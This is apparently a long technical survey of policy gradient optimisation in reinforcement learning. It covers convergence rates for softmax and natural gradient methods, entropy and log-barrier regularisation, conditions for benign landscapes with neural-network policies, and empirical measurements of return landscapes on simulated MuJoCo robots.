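Agarwal and colleagues prove, without giving a rate, that plain softmax policy gradient converges to the optimal value in every state, given exact gradients, a small enough constant step size and a start distribution that includes every state. Their first-order inequality is not enough to prove this, because the slope for each action's softmax parameter includes the factor π(a | s) and so can vanish when a good action has become rare, even if the policy is not optimal. They instead show that every state's value rises to a limit. If an action still had a positive advantage in the limit, its probability would have to tend to zero, and they show that the updates rule this out.

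Mei and colleagues supply one. In a problem with a single state,

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) × gap,

where a* is the best action. This is the weak form of gradient domination with a constant c = 1/π(a*) that depends on the current policy. Since π(a*) tends to 1, its smallest value during training, p_min, is positive, and the gap after t steps is at most of order 1/(p_min² t). A similar bound holds for many states. Mei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/t for every problem, so no better rate in t is possible for this method. From a uniform initial policy in a single-state problem with K actions, p_min is at least 1/K.

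With many states, a uniform start gives no such protection. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct problems with at most three actions per state in which the number of steps is at least

(c₁/α) |S|^m, with m = 2^(c₂/(1 − γ)).

Here |S| is the number of states, α is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The bound is doubly exponential in the effective horizon. It applies to the time needed to reduce the average gap to 0.07 with rewards between −1 and 1, so it holds even for moderate accuracy. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform, and training starts in every state equally often, which keeps the mismatch coefficient to at most |S|.

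The construction is a chain of key states whose delays compound. While the policy still chooses badly in earlier states, the best action in a later state looks inferior, so training lowers its probability. The longer this lasts, the wider the plateau that training must cross once that action looks good. Li and colleagues show that the number of steps each key state needs is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number needed two states earlier. Ignoring constants, a first delay of 10⁴ steps grows to 10⁶, 10⁹, 3 × 10¹³ and then 10²⁰ at every second state along the chain.

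The theorem rules out a general guarantee that plain softmax policy gradients converge at a reasonable speed. It does not predict the delay in any particular application, because it concerns specially built problems and Li and colleagues call the explicit values of its constants uninformative.

### What the natural gradient gains

For a tabular softmax policy, the natural gradient step is simple:

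θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + α A^π(s, a)/(1 − γ).

Both factors that caused the plateaus, d^π_μ(s) and π(a | s), have cancelled. From a uniform initial policy with |A| actions, Agarwal and colleagues bound the gap after T steps by

(1/T) (ln|A|/α + 1/(1 − γ)²).

The bound does not depend on the number of states or on D. With γ = 0.99 and a large step size, about 10,000 steps guarantee a gap of at most 1, when the maximum return is 100.

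Convergence is eventually exponential. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) cites the exact asymptotic factor as exp(−αΔ/(1 − γ)) per step, where α is as in the update above and Δ is the smallest margin by which a best action beats an alternative. If Δ is tiny, the exponential phase starts very late, so no bound that holds for all problems can improve on the order 1/T at a fixed step size.

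These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the natural gradient, because they assume that the algorithm knows the exact advantage of every action in every state. Chi and colleagues note that, with that information, policy iteration shrinks the gap by a factor of γ per round just by picking the action with the highest advantage in each state. The natural gradient is more useful when advantages are only estimates, since it changes the policy gradually.

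### Entropy regularisation and its price

A common remedy for plateaus is to keep the plain gradient but change the objective. Entropy regularisation adds the discounted sum of the policy's entropies, −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s), along the run, multiplied by a temperature τ. Mei and colleagues prove that plain softmax policy gradient then converges exponentially fast to the best policy for the new objective, because the gap to the optimal value of that objective is at most a constant times the squared gradient norm. The constant depends on the smallest action probability, which the entropy bonus keeps away from zero.

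The improvement in the rate is a poor guide to the time spent on the plateau. In the two-action example, the slope becomes p(1 − p)(1 − τθ). At p = 0.001, θ is −6.9, so a temperature of 0.1 makes the initial slope only 1.7 times as large. The time for p to reach one half falls from 1,013 to about 640. A temperature of 1 reduces it to about 154, still far above the natural gradient's 6.9.

However, entropy regularisation shifts the optimum. The best regularised policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. In the two-action example, the worse action keeps a probability of 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), which is 0.005 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 27 per cent at τ = 1. The temperature that shortens the plateau most, τ = 1, therefore loses more than a quarter of the reward. For general problems, Cen and Chi bound the loss by τ ln|A|/(1 −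 γ). With four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 1.4, compared with a maximum return of 100.

Choosing the most probable action after training removes the loss in a single-state problem, because the regularised policy ranks the actions correctly. With more states, regularisation can change the ranking. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the run, while another earns 0.9 and leads to a state with ten equivalent actions that earn nothing. At τ = 0.1 and almost no discounting, choosing randomly among the ten earns an entropy bonus of 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. This exceeds the 0.1 difference in reward, so the regularised optimum prefers the second action.

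Mei and colleagues suggest training with the entropy bonus first and then switching it off. In a single-state problem, the number of steps in the first phase grows like e^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature. This factor is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. They also study lowering the temperature gradually but obtain only partial results. They caution against treating entropy as a solution to exploration, since it encourages randomness regardless of what the agent has yet to learn.

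Agarwal and colleagues use a harsher penalty, the log barrier, which tends to infinity as any action's probability approaches zero, whereas the entropy bonus never exceeds ln|A| per step. Wherever the gradient of the penalised objective is small enough, every action with a positive advantage still has a probability of at least 1/(2|A|), so the gradient cannot be small merely because a good action is rare. This gives a polynomial bound of order 1/ε² for plain gradients, again with a factor of D².

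Entropy regularisation also helps the natural gradient method. Cen and Chi bound the regularised gap by a quantity that is multiplied by 1 − ατ at each step, for step sizes α up to (1 − γ)/τ. At the largest such step size the factor is γ, the same as for policy iteration. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves that convergence becomes quadratic near the regularised optimum and that the method remains stable when policy value estimates contain errors.

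### What sampling changes

Most of these rates assume exact gradients. The table compares them with known results for sampled gradients, where t is the number of steps and ε is the target gap.

| Method | Rate with exact gradients | Main influence on the constant | With sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities as parameters | order 1/t | mismatch coefficient, numbers of states and actions | – |
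| Plain softmax | order 1/t | smallest probability of a best action during training | one state: converges with probability 1 |
| Softmax with log barrier | order 1/√t | mismatch coefficient, numbers of states and actions | polynomial, but not for the final policy |
| Softmax with entropy | exponential, to a shifted optimum | smallest action probability | explicit bound, but exponential in some parameter |
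| Natural softmax | order 1/t, exponential in the long run | effective horizon | can settle on a wrong action; order 1/ε³ samples with a critic |
| Natural softmax with entropy | exponential, to a shifted optimum | effective horizon, temperature, step size | tolerates bounded errors |

The largest change concerns coverage. The natural gradient's bound avoids D only because the exact update improves a state whether or not the policy visits it. In the problem with states A and B, it raises the probability of the good action in B even if the agent almost always stops in A. An algorithm that learns from samples has to visit B first. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for estimated advantages accordingly contains the term

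√((κ ε_stat + D ε_approx)/(1 − γ)³).

ε_stat is the error due to limited data, ε_approx is the error that remains because the chosen features cannot represent the values exactly, and κ measures how well the data cover the features. More samples reduce ε_stat, but D still multiplies ε_approx.

Sampling can also reverse the ranking of methods. As the opening section described, a natural gradient computed from single sampled actions can settle on a wrong action, while the plain gradient cannot. A natural actor-critic method depends less on single draws because it keeps separate estimates of the action values, called the critic. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* reports a sample complexity of order 1/ε³ for the on-policy version, which learns from the current policy's own actions. Halving the target gap ε therefore takes about eight times as much data.

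### Alternatives to softmax, and larger problems

Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, argue that the flat landscape is a reason to replace softmax. They note that softmax with entropy regularisation has no known polynomial guarantee for plain gradients. Their alternative changes both the function that turns scores into probabilities and its regulariser.

The gain comes from probabilities that fall more slowly as scores fall. At the regularised optimum, the scores are action values divided by the temperature, so the search needs to cover only a bounded range of scores. When two actions' scores differ by 20, softmax gives the lower-scoring action a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, while a member of the Tsallis family whose probabilities fall off as an inverse square gives it about 0.4 per cent. Under the Tsallis policy, no action becomes exponentially rare, so the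 constant in the gradient domination inequality stays polynomial.

Labbi and colleagues prove convergence of the final policy with sampled gradients and explicit constants. For the original, unregularised objective, the number of samples required is polynomial with the Tsallis pair and exponential with softmax and entropy. Because of the slower fall, however, the regularised policy with the Tsallis pair chooses bad actions far more often at the same temperature, so the temperature has to be lower for the same loss of reward.

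Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep softmax and the original objective but change the update. Their starting point is that a nearly deterministic wrong policy reinforces itself. Suppose the actions with the earlier rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 have probabilities of 0.001, 0.989 and 0.01. The rare bad action pulls the average reward down to 0.892, so the second-best action is better than average, and its score rises about 70 times as fast as that of the best action.

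Their method multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on the advantage times −ln π(a | s). Actions that are both bad and rare get almost no weight, and in a limiting version every action with a negative advantage drops out. From the start that cost the plain method more than 7,000 steps, the modified one escapes much faster. For the limiting version with exact gradients, Mei and Osband prove global convergence at a rate of order 1/t and bound the time to leave a wrong corner by

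(4K/(Δ ε₀)) ln(π(j)/π(a*)).

Here K is the number of actions, j the wrong action, Δ the difference in reward between a* and j, and ε₀ = 1 − π(j) the initial probability of all other actions together. The bound requires that a* have at least a 1/K share of ε₀. Mei and Osband emphasise that the bound is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities, but it also contains 1/ε₀, which is large in a deep corner. The method stops other actions from reinforcing the wrong choice but doesn't remove the basic softmax plateau, so with only two actions, where there is no third one to cause that reinforcement, it is no faster than the plain gradient. Mei and Osband also construct a case in which states share parameters and the method stops at a suboptimal policy.

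Tabular policies become impractical when states or actions are numerous or continuous. In *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) replace the table with a list of fixed features g(s, a) and give each action a density proportional to exp(θ·g(s, a)). They prove that entropy-regularised gradient flow still converges exponentially. Gradient flow never worsens the objective, and for suitable features the entropy penalty grows without limit as the parameters grow, so the parameters stay bounded. As a result, no part of the policy becomes deterministic, and a single gradient domination constant holds along the whole path. For the natural gradient, *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proved an exponential rate up to an approximation error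 and also analysed gradients estimated from samples.

The result of Chen and colleagues assumes exact values, and its rate constant depends on the starting parameters. It also requires the features to represent the regularised action values of every policy exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this will not always hold in practice. Trigonometric features satisfy the growth condition, but piecewise-linear "hat" functions, a standard choice in numerical work, can violate it.

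## Neural-network policies in theory: which conditions carry over

Each convergence proof so far used formulas specific to one kind of problem, and a neural-network policy has no such formulas. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) explains the benign landscapes of both LQR and finite decision problems with a few shared conditions, which one can also check for a neural network. A network of fixed size generally fails some of them, and the theorems that cover neural policies rely on strong assumptions to restore them.

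### What LQR and finite problems have in common

Policy iteration chooses the best action in every state, assuming that all later actions come from the current policy π. Let B(π′ | π) be the expected return from using π′ for one step and π from then on, averaged over the states that π visits. At π′ = π, the gradient of B with respect to the parameters of π′ is proportional to the gradient of the return. The policy gradient therefore reflects only the effect of changing the policy for one step.

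Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point of the return is globally optimal if the return is differentiable and three conditions hold:

- **Closure under policy improvement.** For every policy in the class, the class also contains its one-step improvement.
- **A benign one-step problem.** For every π in the class, B(π′ | π) has no suboptimal stationary points as a function of the parameters of π′.
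- **Coverage.** The training starts cover all the states that a best policy visits.

The proof starts from a policy π where the gradient of the return is zero. The gradient of B at π′ = π is then also zero. Since the one-step problem is benign, no policy in the class does better than π for one step. By closure, no policy outside the class does either, so deviating from π for one step does not help in any state that π visits. By coverage, π visits every state that the best policy visits. No term in the earlier formula for the gap between two policies is therefore positive, so π is optimal.

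In LQR, improving a linear controller by one step gives another linear controller, and the one-step problem is a convex quadratic. In a finite problem, the class contains every policy, and B is linear in the action probabilities. Closure can also hold for smaller classes. Bhandari and Russo verify it for optimal stopping with threshold rules, which stop once the state crosses an adjustable level.

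If the one-step problem is gradient dominated, the return is too, with a constant larger by a factor of κ/(1 − γ). Like the mismatch coefficient, κ measures how well the initial states cover the relevant states.

### Two choices and one shared parameter

A class can contain the best policy and still not be closed. Suppose an agent chooses R or L twice. Choosing R both times pays 1, choosing L both times pays 0.9, and mixed choices pay nothing. A policy that sees neither the step nor its own first choice has a single parameter, the probability p of R, and its return is

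J(p) = p² + 0.9(1 − p)².

The slope, 3.8p − 1.8, is negative below p ≈ 0.474, so gradient ascent from any lower value ends at p = 0, where the agent always chooses L and earns 0.9. This is a spurious local optimum, because the agent earns 1 at p = 1.

The one-step improvement of "always L" is to choose L first, L after L, and R after R. A policy with one shared probability cannot do this. Suppose now that the policy sees its first choice. Let x be the probability of R at the first step and y the probability of R after R, and assume for simplicity that the agent always chooses L after L. This class is closed and its one-step problems are linear, but the return from the start is

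J = xy + 0.9(1 − x),

and x = y = 0 is still a spurious local optimum. The slopes are y − 0.9 in x and x in y, so under gradient flow the quantity x + y − 0.9 grows in proportion to itself. Ascent reaches RR if x + y starts above 0.9 and ends at LL if it starts below.

This problem lacks coverage, as did the earlier one with states A and B. If a tenth of the training runs start just after an R, the slope in y is always at least 0.1. Once y exceeds 0.9, choosing R first also increases the return, and gradient ascent reaches RR from every starting point.

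For the policy with one shared probability, such starts lower the threshold for p only from 0.474 to 0.444, and the trap disappears only if at least 64 per cent of runs start after an R. Closure and coverage are therefore separate requirements.

Bhandari and Russo do not need closure when the problem has a fixed number of steps and the policy has separate parameters for each step. The class then only needs to contain a policy that is optimal from every state, although the starting states must cover all states that any policy in the class visits. In the example, separate probabilities for each step are not enough. A policy that depends on the step but not on the first choice cannot act optimally after both R and L, and LL remains a local optimum.

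### The conditions for a network of fixed size

The table adds two requirements from the convergence proofs, smoothness and a feasible start, meaning an initial policy with finite cost.

| Condition | LQR | Finite problem, action probabilities as parameters | Neural network of fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | holds | holds | generally fails |
| Benign one-step problem | convex quadratic | linear | generally fails |
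| Coverage | start states vary in every direction | every state is a possible start | needs starts throughout the relevant region |
| Smoothness | on each sublevel set | holds | only with smooth units and bounded weights |
| Feasible start | needs a stabilising controller | any policy | needs stabilising weights if the system is unstable |

Closure generally fails because the best one-step response can switch between actions wherever their values cross, and a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent every pattern of switches. Missing observations make this worse, as they did for reduced-order controllers.

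A large network may come close to closure, with a policy class that contains each improvement up to a small error. Bhandari and Russo bound the loss at a stationary point in this case. If the one-step problems are benign and the error averages at most ε over the visited states, their argument gives a gap in return of at most κε/(1 − γ)². With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, an error of 0.01 makes this bound 100, which is the whole range of possible returns. Larger networks might therefore help by reducing ε, but the bound is too loose to be useful for long tasks.

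The condition on the one-step problem can fail even when closure holds. Take the stable system xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ with Q = R = 1 and the controller u = −abx, a two-layer linear network with one unit per layer. This network can produce every linear controller, as in LQR. But at a = b = 0 both partial derivatives of the cost are zero, and the cost is 1.333 instead of the optimal 1.133. Nearby the cost is about 1.333 − 1.78ab, so this point is a saddle that LQR does not have. The cost depends only on the product ab, so it also has the scaling symmetry found in LQG.

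Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs, can also produce flat regions. If a unit outputs zero in every visited state, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. If every hidden unit does so, training can change only the output biases, and the policy's output is the same in all of those states.

For smooth policies in general, the theoretical guarantees are much weaker. In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) prove convergence to stationary points for a method that stops each rollout at a random time, which makes the gradient estimates unbiased for the infinite-horizon return. A variant that periodically takes a longer step also escapes saddle points, but this requires rewards that are all positive or all negative and a positive definite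 Fisher matrix.

Engineers can meet the reward condition by adding a constant to every reward, which does not change the ranking of policies in an infinite-horizon problem. The Fisher condition is harder to meet. The controller u = −abx has two parameters for one gain, so its Fisher matrix is singular everywhere, and large networks have many similarly redundant parameters. Methods for escaping saddles also do not help at a true local optimum such as LL.

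### Myopic optima and k-step gradients

At p = 0 in the shared-parameter example, a small increase in p mostly adds runs with a single R, which earn nothing. Runs with two Rs have probability p², whose derivative is zero at p = 0, so their higher reward does not affect the gradient. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, call the policy gradient myopic for this reason.

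They propose to test changes for longer. Their method treats a stochastic policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The agent draws one, follows it for k steps, and then draws again. For k = 2 in the example, the agent plays RR with probability p and LL otherwise, so the return becomes

p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1p.

The slope is now 0.1 everywhere, so the local optimum has disappeared. The same change also helps when the policy receives its first choice as input but every run begins in the start state, because the agent tries R followed by R as a unit. This is why the guarantees for the k-step method contain no mismatch coefficient.

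DeWeese and Qu consider costs between −g and g. At any stationary point of the k-step cost that is not a local maximum on the boundary, a policy drawn from the learned distribution has an expected cost within

8γᵏg/(1 − γ)

of the best deterministic policy in the class. If the k-step cost is smooth, projected gradient descent reaches this accuracy with an additional error of order 1/T after T updates. Total costs span a range of 2g/(1 − γ), so the bound is 4γᵏ of that range. With γ = 0.99 it is informative only from k = 138 and reaches 1 per cent of the range at about k = 600. It can be pessimistic, though. In a two-state example with γ = 0.8, the spurious minimum vanishes at k = 3, where the bound is still about twice the whole range.

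The guarantee does not extend directly to neural networks, because the convergence proof for plain gradient descent assigns a separate probability to every deterministic policy. Even 20 distinct observations and two actions give about a million policies. DeWeese and Qu suggest representing the distribution with diffusion models, a type of generative network, but leave this to future work.

The comparison with deterministic policies is also restrictive when observations are limited. If only R followed by L gave a reward of 1, a policy with p = 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.25, while both deterministic policies would get zero. Raising k brings the method closer to trying each complete policy, which makes the landscape trivial but may require an enormous number of trials.

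### Very wide networks

Closure is easier to obtain when the features are fixed. For softmax policies with scores θ·g(s, a) and entropy temperature τ, Chen and colleagues derive a formula that shows why. Written for a return, it is

∇J = τ/(1 − γ) × F × (θ⁺ − θ),

where F is the Fisher matrix averaged over visited states and θ⁺ are the parameters of the improved policy, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/τ). Their assumption that the features represent all action values ensures that θ⁺ exists, so it is closure in a regularised form. Unless F is singular, the gradient vanishes only when the policy equals its own improvement. In a neural network the features change with the weights, and the formula no longer holds exactly.

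Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, recover it approximately by making the network very wide. The score of an action is

f(z) = (1/√m) Σᵣ bᵣ max(0, wᵣ·z),

where z encodes the state and the action, m is the width, and the signs bᵣ stay fixed. Training keeps the weights together within a distance R of their random initial values. If m is large, a typical wᵣ then moves only by about R/√m, so few units switch between active and inactive. The network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, with random features that training barely changes. The critic is a second network of the same design and initialisation.

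Under these conditions, the best of T policies produced by the natural gradient has an expected gap of order ln|A|/((1 − γ)√T), where |A| is the number of actions. The plain gradient reaches a gap of order T^(−1/4) under further assumptions. Both results require the random features to represent the action values of every policy, and this requirement replaces closure. For the natural gradient, the coverage condition bounds how much more often the best policy visits any state-action pair than the training policies do. For the plain gradient, the network must also represent a function built from these visitation ratios.

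The theorem requires extremely wide networks, with width growing as R¹⁰T⁶ for the natural gradient and R¹⁸T⁸ for the plain gradient, where T is the number of updates. For only 100 updates, T⁶ is 10¹² and T⁸ is 10¹⁶, and both bounds are also multiplied by unknown constants. Each update also needs a number of critic steps at least proportional to the width. These conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so smaller networks may well succeed, though the theorem does not explain why they would.

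*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The algorithm first defines the improved policy as a function and then fits a wide network to it with many gradient steps. The proof depends explicitly on closure, here the ability of a wide enough network to approximate each improved policy. Wang and colleagues point out that the fitting is a separate subproblem within every update, which their own methods avoid.

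A network that stays near its initial weights cannot learn substantially new features. Mean-field theory allows the weights to change more. It averages the outputs of the hidden units, so an infinitely wide network can be described by a probability distribution over units, which evolves during training according to a partial differential equation. *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (2020) proves that, with entropy regularisation and suitable initial conditions, every fixed point of this process is globally optimal.

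Proofs of this type usually require the initial units to be spread widely enough that some are close to any unit that would improve the policy. The result describes where training can stop but does not establish whether or how quickly it gets there. A finite network also only approximates the infinite one.

### Connected sets of good policies

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) show in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that, in finite problems, the set of all parameter settings whose return is at least a given value (a superlevel set) is connected for every such value. A continuous path therefore joins any two policies without the return falling below that of the worse one.

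The path comes from mixing visits instead of parameters. Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ spend shares d₁(s) and d₂(s) of their time in state s. For each α between 0 and 1, define

π_α(a | s) = [αd₁(s)π₁(a | s) + (1 − α)d₂(s)π₂(a | s)] / [αd₁(s) + (1 − α)d₂(s)].

Each policy along the path visits every state-action pair with a frequency that is the weighted average of the frequencies under π₁ and π₂, with weights α and 1 − α. The average reward is linear in these frequencies, so it equals αJ(π₁) + (1 − α)J(π₂). The construction assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, which is a strong form of coverage.

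The result also holds for neural policies if the first layer has at least twice as many units as there are states and later layers get steadily narrower. Such a network is large enough to treat every state separately. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each give 10¹⁰ states, and for continuous sensor readings no finite width meets this condition.

Connectedness rules out isolated spurious peaks, because at a level just below the top of such a peak, the superlevel set would have one piece around the peak and another around the better policies. It still allows a shelf. If the return rises, stays constant for a stretch and then rises again, all its superlevel sets are connected, but gradient ascent stops where the shelf begins.

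Zeng and colleagues describe a volcano-shaped function whose superlevel sets are connected (they are discs or rings), even though it has a stationary point at the bottom of its crater. This point is harmless in practice because it is a local minimum of the return, so ascent moves away from it. The softmax problems of Li and colleagues are more serious, because plain gradient ascent can take a doubly exponential number of steps on them even though the training starts cover every state and the superlevel sets are therefore connected.

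The absence of suboptimal stationary points does not always guarantee that the set of optima is connected. Zeng and colleagues construct a function on a rectangle with two separate peaks and no other point where the gradient is zero. The pass between the peaks lies just outside the rectangle. The example is consistent with the earlier theorem on connected optima, which assumes gradient domination on the whole of Euclidean space. It also depends on how the boundary is treated, because projected gradient ascent can stop at the point on the edge nearest to the pass.

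### Nearly linear systems and linearisation

Another approach keeps the system close to LQR. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2023), in *Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators*, add a nonlinear term to the linear dynamics and a term of the same kind to the controller. If the nonlinear part changes slowly enough with its inputs, the cost is strongly convex and smooth in a region around the global optimum. The cost can still be nonconvex elsewhere, so they provide a way to find a starting policy in that region. From there, policy gradient converges exponentially fast to the global optimum. This guarantee depends on the initialisation, whereas the LQR theorem of Fazel and colleagues allows any stabilising start.

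Engineers often justify applying linear theory to a nonlinear machine by linearising it around an equilibrium, which means replacing the dynamics with their first-order approximation there. For smooth dynamics, a controller that stabilises the linearised system also stabilises the nonlinear one from all sufficiently small deviations. If all training runs start close enough to the equilibrium, each linear controller in a given LQR sublevel set has a cost on the nonlinear system close to its LQR cost, so the landscape over that set is nearly the same.

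For larger deviations the approximation can fail completely. Consider

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + xₜ³ + uₜ,

with the controller u = −kx and Q = R = 1. The linearisation at zero is the earlier one-state example, whose best gain is 0.618. In the nonlinear system each step multiplies the state by 1 − k + x², so with this gain the state returns to zero only from |x| < √0.618 ≈ 0.786. From x = 1 it goes to 1.38, then to 3.17, and diverges.

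The cubic term has slope 3x², which is at most 0.03 for |x| ≤ 0.1 but reaches 3 at |x| = 1, so the system is nearly linear only close to zero. For start states of ±1, the cost is finite only for gains between 1 and 2, and the best gain is about 1.37. The optimum of the linearised problem has infinite cost for these start states, so gradient descent cannot start from it.

Training a neural controller only on small deviations from equilibrium leaves its response to large ones mostly undetermined. Close to the equilibrium, the controller's behaviour depends almost entirely on its output and first derivative at that point, and many weight settings agree on both but differ everywhere else.

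## Neural-network policies on simulated robots: what measurements show

Simulated robots meet few of the conditions in these theorems. Their states are continuous, their feet strike the ground abruptly, and their policy networks are far narrower than wide-network theory requires. Researchers have therefore measured the landscapes directly. Some plots show smooth hills, others show cliffs, and a few seem to show functions with no slope. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the policy's actions are random and how many runs are averaged for each plotted point.

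### Probing a landscape with thousands of parameters

A policy network for the standard simulated humanoid, with 376 inputs, 17 outputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, has about 29,000 parameters. Nobody can plot the return as a function of that many variables, so researchers plot slices. They pick one or two directions, change the parameters along them in small steps, and record the return at each step.

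Slices along random directions can miss important features. In 29,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so moving a distance of 1 along it moves the policy only about 0.005 towards a cliff that lies in one specific direction. A random slice also averages curvature over many directions, so at a saddle where 99 per cent of directions curve downwards and 1 per cent curve upwards equally strongly, nearly every random slice looks like a peak. Slices along the gradient show the part of the landscape that training will reach next, but only in that direction, and only if the gradient estimate is accurate.

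Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much the outcome varies, but not why. It also takes many runs, because if one run in ten fails, there is a 35 per cent chance that a set of ten contains no failures.

Researchers can also make many very small changes to a trained policy's parameters and record the spread of returns. This measures sensitivity near that policy but cannot reveal a better policy further away, and the result depends on the size and kind of change.

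### Noisy gradients and a surrogate objective

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested PPO and a related method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Both methods maximise a surrogate for the return, computed from data that the previous policy collected. Let r be the new policy's probability density for a recorded action divided by the old policy's, and let A be the action's estimated advantage. The basic surrogate is the average of rA. TRPO maximises it under a limit on the overall change in the policy. PPO instead averages

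min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip replaces values of r outside the range by the nearest endpoint. An action whose probability has already moved far enough in the favourable direction then adds nothing more to the gradient.

Standard implementations in 2018 estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. Ilyas and colleagues compared such estimates with a nearly exact gradient from ten million pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The estimates agreed poorly with the nearly exact gradient, especially on the humanoid and late in training, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative.

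The policies still improved. If the noise in an estimate is ten times as long as the true gradient and perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.1. A single step then makes little progress, but over many steps the noise partly cancels while the progress adds up.

The critic's value estimates were also inaccurate, off by about 50 per cent on a two-legged walker. Agents that used the critic as a baseline still ended with almost an order of magnitude more reward than agents with no baseline.

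Ilyas and colleagues then plotted slices of the return for the humanoid partway through TRPO training. The surface looked jagged with few runs per point but fairly smooth with many, so most of the jaggedness was sampling noise. The surrogate objective matched the return early in training, but later on, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's steps agreed with the return much better, while PPO's steps still pointed towards lower return. More data would therefore improve PPO's gradient estimate without fully correcting the direction of its update.

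### Linear policies and cliffs

Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht showed in 2018 that the usual MuJoCo walking and running tasks do not require neural networks. They trained linear policies by perturbing the parameters and comparing the results. This matched the sample efficiency of the best deep methods of the time, with at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them, so they could repeat training with hundreds of random seeds. Performance varied widely between seeds, which meant that comparisons based on a handful of runs had been unreliable. Because linear policies can also succeed on these benchmarks, the success of deep networks there is weaker evidence that their optimisation landscape is benign.

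Later work applied random search to networks that other methods had already trained. *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) reports considerably smoother motion on a simulated robot arm, with no change to the reward.

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the return along the policy gradient for many benchmark tasks. The return mostly rose along the gradient in easy tasks with frequent rewards. In tasks with rare rewards, the plots were often flat, and some fluctuated sharply, typically where the agent performed poorly.

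At some checkpoints, the gradient pointed towards a cliff, where the return suddenly drops. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simple policy gradient method without PPO's clipping, did significantly worse from these checkpoints than from others. Sullivan and colleagues expected PPO to do better, because clipping discourages large changes to the policy. The gradient can be correct at such a cliff while the step is too long, as in the one-state LQR example.

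### Returns one update away

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single update can change a policy's return. They took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot from training runs of PPO, TD3 and SAC, with 20 seeds per method and 10 policies per seed. TD3 and SAC are actor-critic methods that reuse old data. From each policy they computed 1,000 alternative next updates, each from different data, and ran every updated policy for 1,000 time steps. The dynamics, start state and evaluated policies were deterministic, so any spread in the returns came from differences in the policies' parameters.

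Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how much their returns varied after a single update. For many of them, up to about 10 per cent of single updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. The failures were sudden. In other tasks, a robot that failed and one that succeeded, both with policies updated from the same starting policy, moved almost identically and collected reward at the same rate until one misstep made the first robot fall or get stuck. The return landscape around such a policy is mostly high, with narrow drops that an average over many runs can hide.

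Rahn and colleagues also interpolated linearly between the parameters of pairs of trained policies. The return usually collapsed along the path between policies from different runs, but almost never between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. A run therefore seems to stay within one family of behaviours, in which straight paths connect fragile policies to robust ones.

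One possible way to make a policy more robust is to test each update before accepting it. The program samples possible next updates and measures the average return of the worst ones. If that average has fallen too far, the program undoes the update. Forty gradient steps with this rule reduced the probability of large drops more than ordinary TD3 training did, but each decision to keep or undo an update requires many extra runs.

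Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, repeated the measurement with PPO on four robots, using 10 seeds each. They also tested the rejection rule and a method that needs less computation. In that method, the critic predicts a whole distribution of returns, and the program subtracts a penalty from the advantage when the distribution has heavy tails. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update.

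| Robot | PPO | PPO with rejected updates | Distributional critic with tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, runs) | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 799 | 643 | 196 |

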